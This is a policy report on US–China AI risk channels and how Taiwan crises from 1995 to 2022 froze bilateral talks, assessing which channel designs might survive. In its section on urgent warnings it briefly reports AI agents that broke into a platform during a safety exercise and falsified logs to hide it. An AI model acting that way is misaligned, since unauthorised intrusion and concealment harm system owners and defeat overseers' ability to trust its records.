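# US–China AI risk channels and Taiwan Strait crises: which designs would survive a freeze

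## What the channels are and how a Taiwan crisis closes them

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced artificial intelligence, and their governments have begun to discuss its dangers, though with long gaps between talks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The White House fact sheet calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, according to an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which presents the two texts side by side.

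Four years earlier, Beijing had shown how quickly it could close such arrangements. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced that it was stopping eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States. The eight, most of which had no connection with Taiwan, included meetings between military officers, cooperation against drug trafficking and talks on climate change.

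In this report, an AI risk channel is any regular means by which Americans and Chinese exchange information or warnings about dangers from AI, whether or not officials run it. A freeze occurs when a government halts a channel for political reasons, whether it announces the halt or simply stops answering. The practical problem is to find a design that would survive the next freeze and still be worth having.

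### Taiwan as a trigger

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy. The Chinese Communist Party regards the island as part of its territory and has promised to take it one day, by force if necessary. For that reason, DW's *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit* (2022) explains, Beijing objects to any foreign government having formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. Washington switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and has no embassy on the island, but it maintains unofficial relations. *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin* (2026), from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, describes how the United States combines a "one China" policy with ties to Taipei and a commitment to help the island defend itself. American diplomats customarily say that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, while Beijing would prefer them to say it "opposes" independence.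 According to the Chinese account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* examines, Trump repeated the "does not support" wording.

Two kinds of American act strain this arrangement often enough to count as triggers, meaning Taiwan-related acts that prompt a freeze. One is a visit by a senior politician, which Beijing sees as dealings between states. The other is an arms sale, which Beijing opposes by citing a communiqué of 17 August 1982. People's Daily Online's *China urges utmost prudence in U.S. approach to Taiwan question* (2026) quotes the US government's statement in the communiqué that "it intends gradually to reduce its sale of arms to Taiwan". The Reagan administration, which signed the communiqué, made that intention depend on China's keeping to a peaceful approach, and an American law of 1979 directs the government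 to make defensive weapons available to the island. Each government can therefore cite a document to support its position, and neither thinks it started the quarrel.

An arms sale can draw protests more than once, because deliveries come years after approvals. On 6 October 2026, less than two weeks after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to reports that Taiwan had received two F-16V fighter jets and expected 64 more within the year, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. arms sales to China's Taiwan region* (2026). By then, a much larger package worth $14 billion had stalled in Washington, according to Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026). If Trump releases it, that will be the next test of the AI channel.

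A trigger does not always produce a freeze. When Washington announced arms packages worth more than $11 billion in December 2025, Beijing ordered the freezing of assets that 20 American defence-related companies and 10 executives held in China, and its foreign ministry called Taiwan "the first red line" in relations with the United States (TRT World, *China sanctions US defence firms, executives over record Taiwan arms sales*). In September 2026, Beijing instead threatened to cancel the coming summit if the United States approved new arms sales beforehand (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026).

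Compared with these, stopping talks has some advantages for China. It costs little money, everyone sees it at once, and Beijing can reverse it at any time. It is also a form of linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on conduct on another, and linkage works best on talks that the other side wants. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's view of the earlier official AI talks to its view of the climate talks. Beijing seems to have seen both as technical discussions, but also as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship. Climate was the eighth item on the August 2022 list. If the comparison holds, a freeze would reach the AI talks early, and their technical content would not protect them.

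### The jobs of a channel

People who call for "a channel" on AI risk may have any of several purposes in mind, and a freeze disrupts some of them much more than others.

The least demanding job for a channel is exchanging views, which is the only job the published texts describe for the SI Dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Voice of America that the most realistic aim is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

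Agreeing on definitions is harder. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit, warns that the two governments use the same words for different ends, such as "secure" and "controllable", which can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology and national security against foreigners. The incident channel also needs a defined threshold above which one government tells the other. Two analysts gave VOA different examples of what might qualify. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks a likely case is an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on cases that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking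 a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. An agent that broke into a Chinese server but damaged nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

Another purpose of the channels is to exchange routine information. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which serves a separate purpose, urgent warning.

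The case for urgent warning is that it could prevent a dangerous misreading. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy holds that when major powers already distrust each other deeply, one of them could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If the target had been a hospital network in Shanghai, its defenders would have seen a coordinated intrusion from American systems, with signs of concealment, and would have had little reason to think it was an accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of any incident that touches nuclear command and control.

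The last job is review after an incident, when specialists from both sides go over what happened and how each side responded. Kimmel wants the governments to talk directly about the incidents they have observed and the lessons they drew.

Views and routine information partly keep their value through a freeze of a year or more, but both go out of date quickly because AI changes from month to month. Urgent warnings cannot wait, because a message explaining an intrusion is very useful in the first hours and almost useless once the other government has decided what the intrusion was. A review can wait a few weeks, but after a year the logs may be gone and the company will probably have replaced the model.

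The effect of a freeze on definitions depends on whether the two governments have already agreed on them. An agreed threshold is already in a document, so a freeze does it no harm. Without one, a warning line has little to carry, even if both sides leave it open. In Triolo's sequence, each government first needs domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two must settle a threshold. Technical staff would also have to run the channel. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not disclose who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A freeze at that stage would stop the meetings at which officials could settle these points, so the warning channel would fail even if neither government closed it.

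### Kinds of channel

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. An *official dialogue*, or Track 1, brings together serving officials who act for their governments. The SI Dialogue is one example. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI talks in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the chairs. *Track 1.5* talks mix outside experts with serving officials who attend in a private capacity, so the officials can listen and float ideas without committing anyone. The Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, for years ran a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons with a partner in Beijing. *Track 2* talks involve only scientists, scholars and former officials. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 12 such dialogues on AI between China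 and the West, according to Kimmel.

A *working group* is a standing body of specialists from both governments with a fixed schedule and a narrow task. In the best-known example, officers from the two militaries meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they held one working group in Hawaii in May 2026 and another in Shanghai in November, where they also settled the topics for 2027. American and Chinese officials also meet in multilateral forums, where a third party controls the schedule or shares control of it. At a 2026 conference of defence chiefs in Canada, for example, the Chinese delegation met American representatives separately, according to the same article.

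A *hotline* is a dedicated line for urgent contact, such as the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries, and it works only if someone at the other end picks up. A *notice* is a one-way message that an agreement or settled practice requires, and it needs no meeting or reply. Washington and Moscow, for instance, agreed in 1988 to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. An *exemption* is a promise, made before any crisis, that a named channel will stay open whatever else the two governments suspend. For AI, it might be a single sentence committing both sides to keep the incident line staffed even while they hold no other talks. The sentences that Washington and Beijing published in September contain no such promise.

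One arrangement can combine several of these. The incident channel of September 2026 could become a hotline, a system of notices, or a working group that also has a phone line, and the two governments have not yet said which.

### How a channel stops

The August 2022 list cancelled three military items and suspended the other five, including legal assistance in criminal matters and the climate talks. The choice of verb may matter less than it seems to, but the two verbs apply to different kinds of items. In an American translation of the list, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), the three cancelled items are a telephone call between commanders, a working meeting between defence officials and a meeting under the MMCA. Cancelling a meeting removes one event, and the agreement behind it can remain in place. A suspension applies to continuing work and at least implies that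 it may resume. Both are public, so the other government knows what has stopped and can ask what it would take to start again.

A freeze can also happen without an announcement. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link. Nobody had cancelled the hotline, but according to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. A visit can lapse in a similar way when one government proposes dates and the other approves none of them, so there is never a scheduled meeting to cancel. Such halts are harder to date and to protest because the government responsible can blame a scheduling problem.

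Washington sometimes halts contact too. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put off a trip to China over the same balloon. An exemption that bound only the Chinese side would therefore leave the United States free to suspend talks, and an American president under pressure from Congress might find an exemption just as hard to keep as Chinese leaders would.

### Four tests of survival

The same four questions apply to each case below: did the channel keep meeting, did urgent messages get through, how long was the gap, and did the channel carry anything useful?

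If a working group is due to meet twice a year and still does so in the months after an arms sale, that is some evidence that it can withstand political tension. Talks held only when both sides want them have no scheduled date to miss, so their record is weaker evidence either way. A hotline for urgent messages is tested only when someone tries to use it, so a crisis in which nobody dialled it doesn't show whether it would have worked.

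A gap in talks is best measured from the last real contact before the trigger to the first real contact after it, since leaders often announce that talks will resume well before anybody meets. A gap does not by itself prove a freeze. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two countries went more than two years without another round of official AI talks after May 2024. That period included an American election and a change of administration, as well as quarrels over Taiwan.

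Usefulness is the hardest to judge. A fair standard is whether someone learned something they would not otherwise have known, or acted differently because of the talks. Many official talks fall short. Kimmel, who has sat through some, recalls dialogues that turned into airings of grievances. He grants that either government may want to talk without doing anything, to get a line in a summit document or a reputation for responsibility. He also asked seven former US officials with experience of such dialogues to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave only two, nuclear risk and the repair of flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive talks. Six participants in Track 2 work were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The thirteen respondents came largely from Kimmel's professional contacts, so the ratings are only suggestive.

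Usefulness also conflicts with the other three tests. A government that wants to punish Washington gains little by stopping a seminar that nobody there would miss. A dialogue of pleasantries may continue through repeated crises for that reason, but it does not pass, because it is not useful. The information a channel carries creates a similar conflict. Triolo thinks that an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The details that make a warning credible (which system, which weakness, how far the intruder got) are those a security service would least want to give a rival during a Taiwan crisis.

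## Visits and arms sales, 1995 to 2011

China was halting talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan decades before Pelosi's visit. Shirley Kan tracked the earlier cases for the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Her report, *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), lists senior visits, talks and exercises between the two militaries from 1993 onwards. It omits many port calls, educational exchanges and multilateral meetings, so a gap in the list does not prove that there was no contact.

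The contacts at stake in 1995 had resumed fairly recently. Washington had suspended them in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing, and did not send another senior defence official to China until November 1993.

### The visa for Lee Teng-hui, 1995–96

On 22 May 1995 the Clinton administration decided to give Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. The administration had opposed the visit, but both houses of Congress had voted for it almost unanimously. Another report from the Congressional Research Service calls the decision a pivotal event in that year's downturn in relations.

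China first retaliated the same day, when the People's Liberation Army (PLA), its military, ended air force commander Yu Zhenwu's visit to the United States five days early. Defence Minister Chi Haotian then postponed a visit of his own, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

On 28 May Beijing postponed consultations on missile technology and nuclear cooperation, as well as visits by two American officials, including the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute* counted this as China's fourth action since the visa decision. The Independent's *Peking punishes US over Lee* (1995), a Reuters dispatch, called it the strongest so far.

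On 17 April the two foreign ministers agreed that officials and experts should meet periodically about exports that might help other countries build missiles. That agreement did not stop Beijing from cancelling a meeting due on 12 June. The State Department regretted the cancellation, according to a briefing that the Federation of American Scientists has preserved. Washington had asked for the talks because it suspected Chinese firms of making such exports, so Beijing lost little by cancelling them.

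On 13 July 1995 both governments made conciliatory statements about Taiwan. *U.S., China Exchange Conciliatory Words* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported these as small steps back from confrontation, but eight days later the PLA began firing ballistic missiles towards target areas in the East China Sea. It held further exercises until November, and in March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it launched four missiles into waters near the island's two main ports. The United States responded by sending two aircraft carriers.

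Even so, a surprising amount of contact continued. About a month after the July missile launches, the commander of China's Guangzhou military region flew to Hawaii to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War and met the US defence secretary there. In September, American military mapping teams were in China to set up satellite tracking stations. In October, the president of the US National Defense University toured Chinese bases and became the first American to see the satellite control centre in Xian. Clinton and China's president, Jiang Zemin, also met in New York that month. From 9 to 17 March 1996, while the PLA was firing missiles into the sea off Taiwan, the Pentagon's top health official was in China, where he signed a memorandum on military medicine.

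By the tests in the previous section, the two militaries kept meeting, but these visits gave neither side a dependable way to send an urgent message. On 7 March, the day before the launches began, Defense Secretary William Perry warned a senior Chinese official, Liu Huaqiu, of "grave consequences" if the PLA attacked Taiwan. He could do so in person because Liu happened to be in Washington for a dinner. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who headed the US Pacific Command, later told a Chinese naval officer about his thoughts during the crisis, saying, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number."

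Senior contacts resumed in 1996. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy went to China in June. By October, John Holum, the arms control director whose visit Beijing had postponed, was holding talks there. He spoke of a trend towards collaboration and said arms sales to Taiwan had come up several times, according to USINFO's *Transcript* of his press conference. Chi Haotian finally visited the United States in December 1996, more than eighteen months after the visa decision. During the visit, the Pentagon handed over a draft of what became the MMCA.

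Beijing kept its own channel with Taipei shut for much longer. Because neither government recognised the other, they dealt through two nominally private bodies, Taipei's Straits Exchange Foundation and Beijing's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits. Their heads had met in Singapore in 1993. In June 1995 China suspended their second round of talks and recalled its ambassador from Washington, according to *Sino-US ties* (Chen 1995). In January 1997, with the talks still suspended, the head of the Beijing body, Wang Daohan, visited the Pentagon and met an assistant secretary of defence. The two heads did not meet again until October 1998.

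Unofficial status did not protect these bodies. That is a warning for anyone relying on it to keep an AI channel open, although the comparison is imperfect because both bodies negotiated on instructions from their governments, which independent scientists do not.

### Gingrich in Taipei, 1997

In April 1997 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei for a few hours at the end of an Asian tour that had included China. As Speaker, he was second in line to the presidency, as Pelosi was in 2022. Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, describes Beijing's reaction as relatively muted.

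Military contacts grew that year. A week before Gingrich arrived in Taiwan, Chinese warships finished their first visit to a port on the US west coast. In May the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, visited China, and in August his Chinese counterpart received a 19-gun salute at the Pentagon. Jiang came to Washington for a summit in October. In December the two sides held the first Defense Consultative Talks, a regular meeting just below the level of defence minister.

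Several explanations are possible. Gingrich was a Republican and Clinton a Democrat, so Beijing could treat the trip as Congress's affair. Gingrich had also gone to China first. Most of all, both governments were repairing relations after the missile crisis, and Jiang wanted his summit. A single case cannot show which of these mattered, but it shows that a top-level visit could pass without a freeze when Beijing had something to lose.

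Beijing did not regard its restraint as a precedent. In 2022 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, mentioned both Speakers' visits and warned that "a previous mistake does not make the following mistake legitimate."

### The arms sale of October 2008

An American administration must notify Congress before it makes a large arms sale, and in this period Beijing usually reacted to the notification, long before any weapons arrived. A minor freeze in the autumn of 2007 followed this pattern. After notifications in September and November, China refused to hold some military exchanges, including the MMCA safety meeting due in October. In November it turned away an American aircraft carrier from Hong Kong, as well as two minesweepers that needed fuel as a storm approached. Political meetings continued, however. That same month China's defence minister received Defense Secretary Robert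 Gates and agreed in principle to a defence telephone link, and the Defense Consultative Talks went ahead in Washington on 3 December.

The larger case began on 3 October 2008, when the Bush administration notified Congress of sales worth about $6.5 billion, including Patriot missiles and Apache helicopters. The PLA suspended some exchanges with the US military, and China halted talks on non-proliferation. A Pentagon spokesman complained of "continued politicization" of military exchanges.

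In December David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, went to Beijing but failed to restart the exchanges. He returned at the end of February 2009 and held the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), a regular meeting of defence officials from the two countries. He called that trip's meetings the best set of talks he had experienced, though they produced little and the Chinese side again complained about arms sales. The exchanges had resumed just under five months after the notification.

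Sedney's talks reopened the channel but did not change how either navy behaved. Days later, between 4 and 8 March, Chinese ships and aircraft harassed two unarmed American surveillance ships in the Yellow Sea and the South China Sea, risking a collision.

Other contacts had continued throughout. In November 2008, with the financial crisis at its worst, President Hu Jintao attended the G20 summit in Washington. The two governments held their regular economic dialogue in Beijing in December, and their navies coordinated patrols against pirates off Somalia in January 2009.

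Research into American servicemen missing since the Korean War also continued. Under an arrangement of April 2008, the PLA searched its own archives for traces of them, and the Pentagon paid up to $150,000 a year for the work. The first report covered October 2008 to April 2009, a period that included the entire freeze, and later reports covered the months of the 2010 and 2011 freezes. The task was narrow, and the PLA could do it and write it up alone, without meetings that either side could cancel. The results were modest. The first report consisted of 25 pages of summaries, and the Americans never saw the archival documents themselves.

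The halt to non-proliferation talks is harder to assess. In April 2008, American and Chinese experts held their first talks on nuclear weapons strategy. Eighteen months later, Gates was still pressing a senior Chinese general to follow them up. The arms sale may have contributed to the delay. But even before the sale, China had failed to act on a 2006 summit agreement to discuss nuclear arms, and it probably had its own reasons to avoid the subject.

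### The arms sale of January 2010

On 29 January 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of sales worth about $6.4 billion, again including Patriot missiles. The next day China threatened to postpone some military exchanges with the United States, as well as deputy ministers' meetings on international security, arms control and non-proliferation. It also threatened to impose sanctions on the companies involved and to let the sale affect its cooperation on international and regional problems.

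The disruption that followed was patchier than the announcement had suggested. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg had to postpone meetings in Beijing planned for February, but he held them in early March. The carrier *Nimitz* called at Hong Kong in February. On 22 February the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Mike Mullen, said he knew of no military activity already under way that China had called off. The two sides had discussed major visits but had not scheduled them, so Beijing could leave them unscheduled. Chinese officers stayed away from a conference at the US Naval War College, and the PLA declined to host some visiting American officers and students.

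Leaders and economic officials kept meeting. Hu went to Washington in April for the Nuclear Security Summit, a multilateral meeting. In May the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting of senior officials from both governments, took place in Beijing as planned. The US delegation included the head of the US Pacific Command and an assistant secretary of defence, so a mainly civilian dialogue let senior defence officials meet during a military freeze. The conversation was poor. Rear Admiral Guan Youfei berated the Americans for a long list of faults, and the PLA turned down an offer of briefings on the new US defence and nuclear reviews. The PLA accepted a briefing on the nuclear review only in December, when the Defense Consultative Talks next met.

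In June, when Gates was travelling to Singapore for a conference of defence ministers, the PLA declined to host him in China. Observers blamed the arms sale, but Kan points to the sinking of a South Korean warship as another possible cause. South Korea had announced on 20 May that North Korea sank the ship, and Beijing, which continued to support North Korea, may have found the arms sale a convenient excuse. China's defence minister later said only that the timing had been difficult.

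In late September the PLA told a visiting Pentagon official that it wanted to resume all exchanges. The MMCA's annual meeting took place in Honolulu in mid-October, eight and a half months after the sale. Gates reached Beijing on 9 January 2011, ten days before Hu's state visit to the White House. The PLA had invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu's visit.

### The arms sale of September 2011

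The arms sales notified on 21 September 2011 were worth about $5.9 billion, most of it for upgrading Taiwan's existing F-16 fighters. China's response was milder than its responses to the two earlier arms sales. The PLA postponed a visit by the head of the US Pacific Command, a tour by the US Army Band, a joint drill against piracy in the Gulf of Aden, and a joint medical exercise with a Chinese hospital ship.

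Talks soon recovered. Hu and Obama met in Hawaii in November, and the two governments held their annual trade talks in China the same month. On 7 December, eleven weeks after the sale, the PLA hosted the Defense Consultative Talks in Beijing. Xi Jinping, then vice president, visited the Pentagon in February 2012 and received full military honours.

The postponed events took much longer to resume. A new head of the Pacific Command visited China in June 2012. The navies held their first joint exercise against piracy that September, almost a year after the sale, and the band arrived at the end of October. Dating the end of the freeze by the first high-level talks would therefore put it nine or ten months too early for most of the cooperation that Beijing had interrupted.

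### The episodes compared

The table below measures time from the visa decision or the notification to Congress, except for the talks with Taipei, where it measures time from their suspension.

| Trigger | What China stopped or delayed | What went on | Time until contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa for Lee Teng-hui, May 1995 | Senior military visits; talks on missiles and nuclear cooperation; talks with Taipei | Mapping, medical and academic exchanges between the militaries; a presidents' meeting | Arms control talks within 17 months; defence minister's visit after 18 months; Taipei talks after more than 3 years |
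| Gingrich in Taipei, April 1997 | No notable cut | Military visits; a summit | No gap |
| Sale of about $6.5 billion, October 2008 | Some military exchanges; non-proliferation talks | Economic dialogue; Hu's trip to Washington; patrols against piracy; archive research | Just under 5 months to the DPCT |
| Sale of about $6.4 billion, January 2010 | Some military exchanges; deputy ministers' meetings on security and arms control | Economic dialogue; Hu's trip to Washington; archive research | 8½ months to the MMCA meeting; 11 months to Gates's visit |
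| Sale of about $5.9 billion, September 2011 | A commander's visit; two joint exercises; a band's tour | Presidents' meeting; trade talks; archive research | 11 weeks to defence talks; about a year to the exercise against piracy |

China cut military contacts in every freeze, and in 1995 it cut them first. One reason is that Washington valued them more than Beijing did. Kan notes a long-running debate in the United States over whether officials who prize such contacts give the PLA leverage. Kurt Campbell, who handled Asia policy at the Pentagon in the 1990s and later at the State Department, offered another reason in 2014. China deters others by keeping them uncertain, he argued, so it benefits when American officers know less about the PLA. If he is right, China's military loses less than the American side when contacts stop.

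Three of the four freezes also extended to talks on arms control or non-proliferation, which resemble AI risk talks more closely than ship visits do. These talks were technical and dealt with dangers to third countries as well as to the two governments, but neither quality kept them open. They do not appear among the things China postponed in 2011, perhaps because Beijing had decided to spare them or because no round was due.

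Beijing did not suspend economic talks or leaders' meetings in any of the three arms-sale freezes, and Clinton and Jiang also met during the first freeze. This is mildly encouraging for the AI dialogue, which began inside the trade consultations between He Lifeng and Bessent, because being part of trade talks might protect it better than being part of security talks. That protection may have weakened since, however, because Beijing threatened in September 2026 to cancel a summit over arms sales.

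Planned leaders' visits and a change of president also seem to have shortened some freezes. Gates's invitation came just before Hu's state visit, and the December 2011 talks came two months before Xi's visit. In early 2009 a new American president had just taken office. An AI channel might therefore reopen quickly if it closed shortly before a planned summit, but it could stay shut for a year or more if no summit was planned.

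Five episodes, only four of them freezes, are too few to establish a rule, and the three arms sales all came within three years, under one Chinese leader. Beijing's announcements are also a better guide to what it wanted Washington to notice than to what it did afterwards. In 2010 Beijing announced that it was postponing military exchanges, but three weeks later the most senior American officer could not name an exchange that had been interrupted. Beijing's refusal to host Gates that June did more damage, and it had not mentioned this in any announcement.

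## The eight measures after Pelosi's visit in August 2022

Beijing's response to Pelosi's visit was much harsher than its response to the arms sale of 2011. She landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022 and left the next day. On 4 August the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan and fired missiles over the island. *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022) reports that the White House summoned China's ambassador, Qin Gang, that night to protest. On 5 August Beijing announced sanctions on Pelosi and her family, and a few hours later the foreign ministry published a list of eight measures. China announced all eight at once, whereas in 1995 it had added measures one at a time over several weeks.

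Relations had been improving slightly until the visit. The two defence ministers had met in Singapore in June, and the foreign ministers had met in Indonesia soon afterwards. Xi had a domestic reason to look firm, because he expected a party congress later that year to give him a third term as leader.

### The eight items

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the word "canceling" for three items, all of them military.

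One measure cancelled a talk between theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in a region. In the Chinese original, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute reproduces, the ministry cancelled the *arranging* of a phone call, so Beijing gave up less than the English text implies. Yeung notes in *China suspends cooperation with US on range of issues* that neither government had announced a date for a call. However, Torode (2022) reports in *Scrapping U.S.-China military talks deepens risk at dangerous time* that, according to diplomats, the US military had been pressing for more such calls as Chinese forces spread across Asia.

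Beijing also cancelled the Defence Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), which the two defence departments had held annually since 2005 and had recently devoted largely to crisis management. Beijing had never cancelled a round before, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*.

The MMCA meetings were the last of the three. They had failed before, and not always over Taiwan. In 2020, China did not appear for a scheduled video meeting. The United States accused it of breaking the agreement, and China replied that the Americans had tried to force a meeting before the two sides had settled the agenda.

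The ministry used the word "suspending" for the other five items, which were the repatriation of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, work against transnational crime, work against drug trafficking, and talks on climate change. The first four overlap considerably, since drug trafficking is a transnational crime and prosecutors use legal assistance to pursue it. The eight items therefore fall into three fields: defence, law enforcement and climate.

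Washington had something to lose in each field. Chinese factories make many of the ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Both Trump and Biden had obtained Chinese promises to help fight the trade, though American officials complained about how Beijing carried them out. According to The Diplomat, China had recently become more willing to discuss the return of illegal migrants and the cases of Americans it had barred from leaving the country. Three of those Americans had returned home in the autumn of 2021. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, had visited China twice that year, when no other member of Biden's cabinet had gone, and the two governments had reached a joint deal at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference.

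The five suspended items did not all return before the three cancelled ones, though The Diplomat had read "suspending" as a hint that they might. Climate talks resumed relatively early, and Kerry was in Beijing for them in July 2023. But cooperation against drugs, which Beijing had only suspended, did not resume until the presidential summit that also restored the three cancelled military talks.

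### What stayed open

Beijing had recalled its ambassador in 1995 but did not do so in 2022. On the day it issued the list, a minister at its Washington embassy briefed reporters on China's position. Contact between the presidents also continued. A week later Kurt Campbell, by then the White House coordinator for the region, confirmed that Biden and Xi had discussed meeting in person during their last call and that their teams were still working on it (White House, *On the Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell*, 2022). The two presidents met in Bali in November. Some unofficial talks on AI also went on.

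Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Xue (2022), in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan*, that the surviving military channels were high-level ones. The cancelled talks, he said, were lower-level, more scripted and better at building understanding over time. The same pattern would be a problem for AI channels. Two presidents can calm a quarrel, but they would need specialists to work out from server logs whether an intrusion was an accident, and those specialists would be at the level that Beijing cut.

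Some contact continued even at that level. In December 2022, officials from the two defence departments met, some in person and some by video, to discuss the new American defence strategy and the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. and PRC Hold Working Level Meeting on DoD 2022 Annual Report* (2022). China had reason to attend, since it could object to what the Americans had written about it. In August 2023, a Chinese officer met his American counterpart at a conference of defence chiefs in Fiji that the US Indo-Pacific Command co-hosted.

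The economic channels survived most clearly. Beijing did not interrupt trade talks, in which it hoped to persuade Biden to lift Trump's tariffs. Three weeks after announcing the eight measures, it even signed a new agreement with an American regulator.

### The audit agreement of 26 August

Companies that sell shares on American exchanges must let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect their auditors' work. Congress set up the board as a non-profit corporation to protect investors. More than 50 jurisdictions complied with its inspections, and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. The Chinese securities regulator restricted American access to audit documents in 2009 on national security grounds. A 2013 memorandum and a 2016 trial of inspections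 did not solve the problem.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in 2020, bars affected companies from trading on American markets if the PCAOB finds for three years in a row that a foreign authority is obstructing it. The board made its first such finding against China in 2021, so the ban could start in 2024, and the Senate had passed a bill to bring it forward to 2023. About 200 Chinese firms, worth some $1.3 trillion, were at risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). By late August 2022, the SEC had named more than 160 companies as non-compliant, TechNode (2022) reports.

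On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's finance ministry. Two further agreements, one on inspections and one on investigations, accompanied it. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three main terms:

- The board alone chooses which audit firms and which audits it examines, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors can see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep what they need.
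- It can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on those audits.

Chinese officials described the agreement differently. They stressed reciprocity and said the host country's regulator would assist with each inspection. They also said the Americans would work from Hong Kong, and Chinese officials would hand over the documents and sit in on the interviews. The two governments did not publish the text, reportedly at Beijing's request, so outsiders could not tell which description was more accurate. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the first batch of firms chosen for inspection included no companies run by China's central government.

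The agreement nevertheless worked, at least at first. The board's chair, Erica Williams, told her inspectors to be in place by mid-September. On 15 December the board confirmed that it had been able to inspect and investigate completely that year and that it could withdraw its 2021 findings, according to an account on the brokerage platform Moomoo. American inspectors were going through audit files that China had guarded for more than a decade, during the same months that Beijing refused to discuss safe distances between ships. These inspections were more intrusive than anything either government has proposed for the SI Dialogue.

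Beijing accepted this because refusing would have risked the delisting of Chinese companies from US exchanges. The Congressional Research Service thinks the 2020 act probably prompted the deal, and the Chinese regulator said it hoped the cooperation would allow companies to avoid delisting. The threat was also unusually hard to bargain away because Congress had written the penalty and its timetable into law, so Beijing could not expect a friendlier White House to drop it.

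The case is limited as evidence because the regulators had been negotiating long before Pelosi's trip and may have settled most of the terms by August. If so, Beijing only decided to keep a nearly finished deal, which is a weaker test than starting one in the middle of a crisis. But it gave up other things that month, including a climate dialogue that had recently produced a joint agreement.

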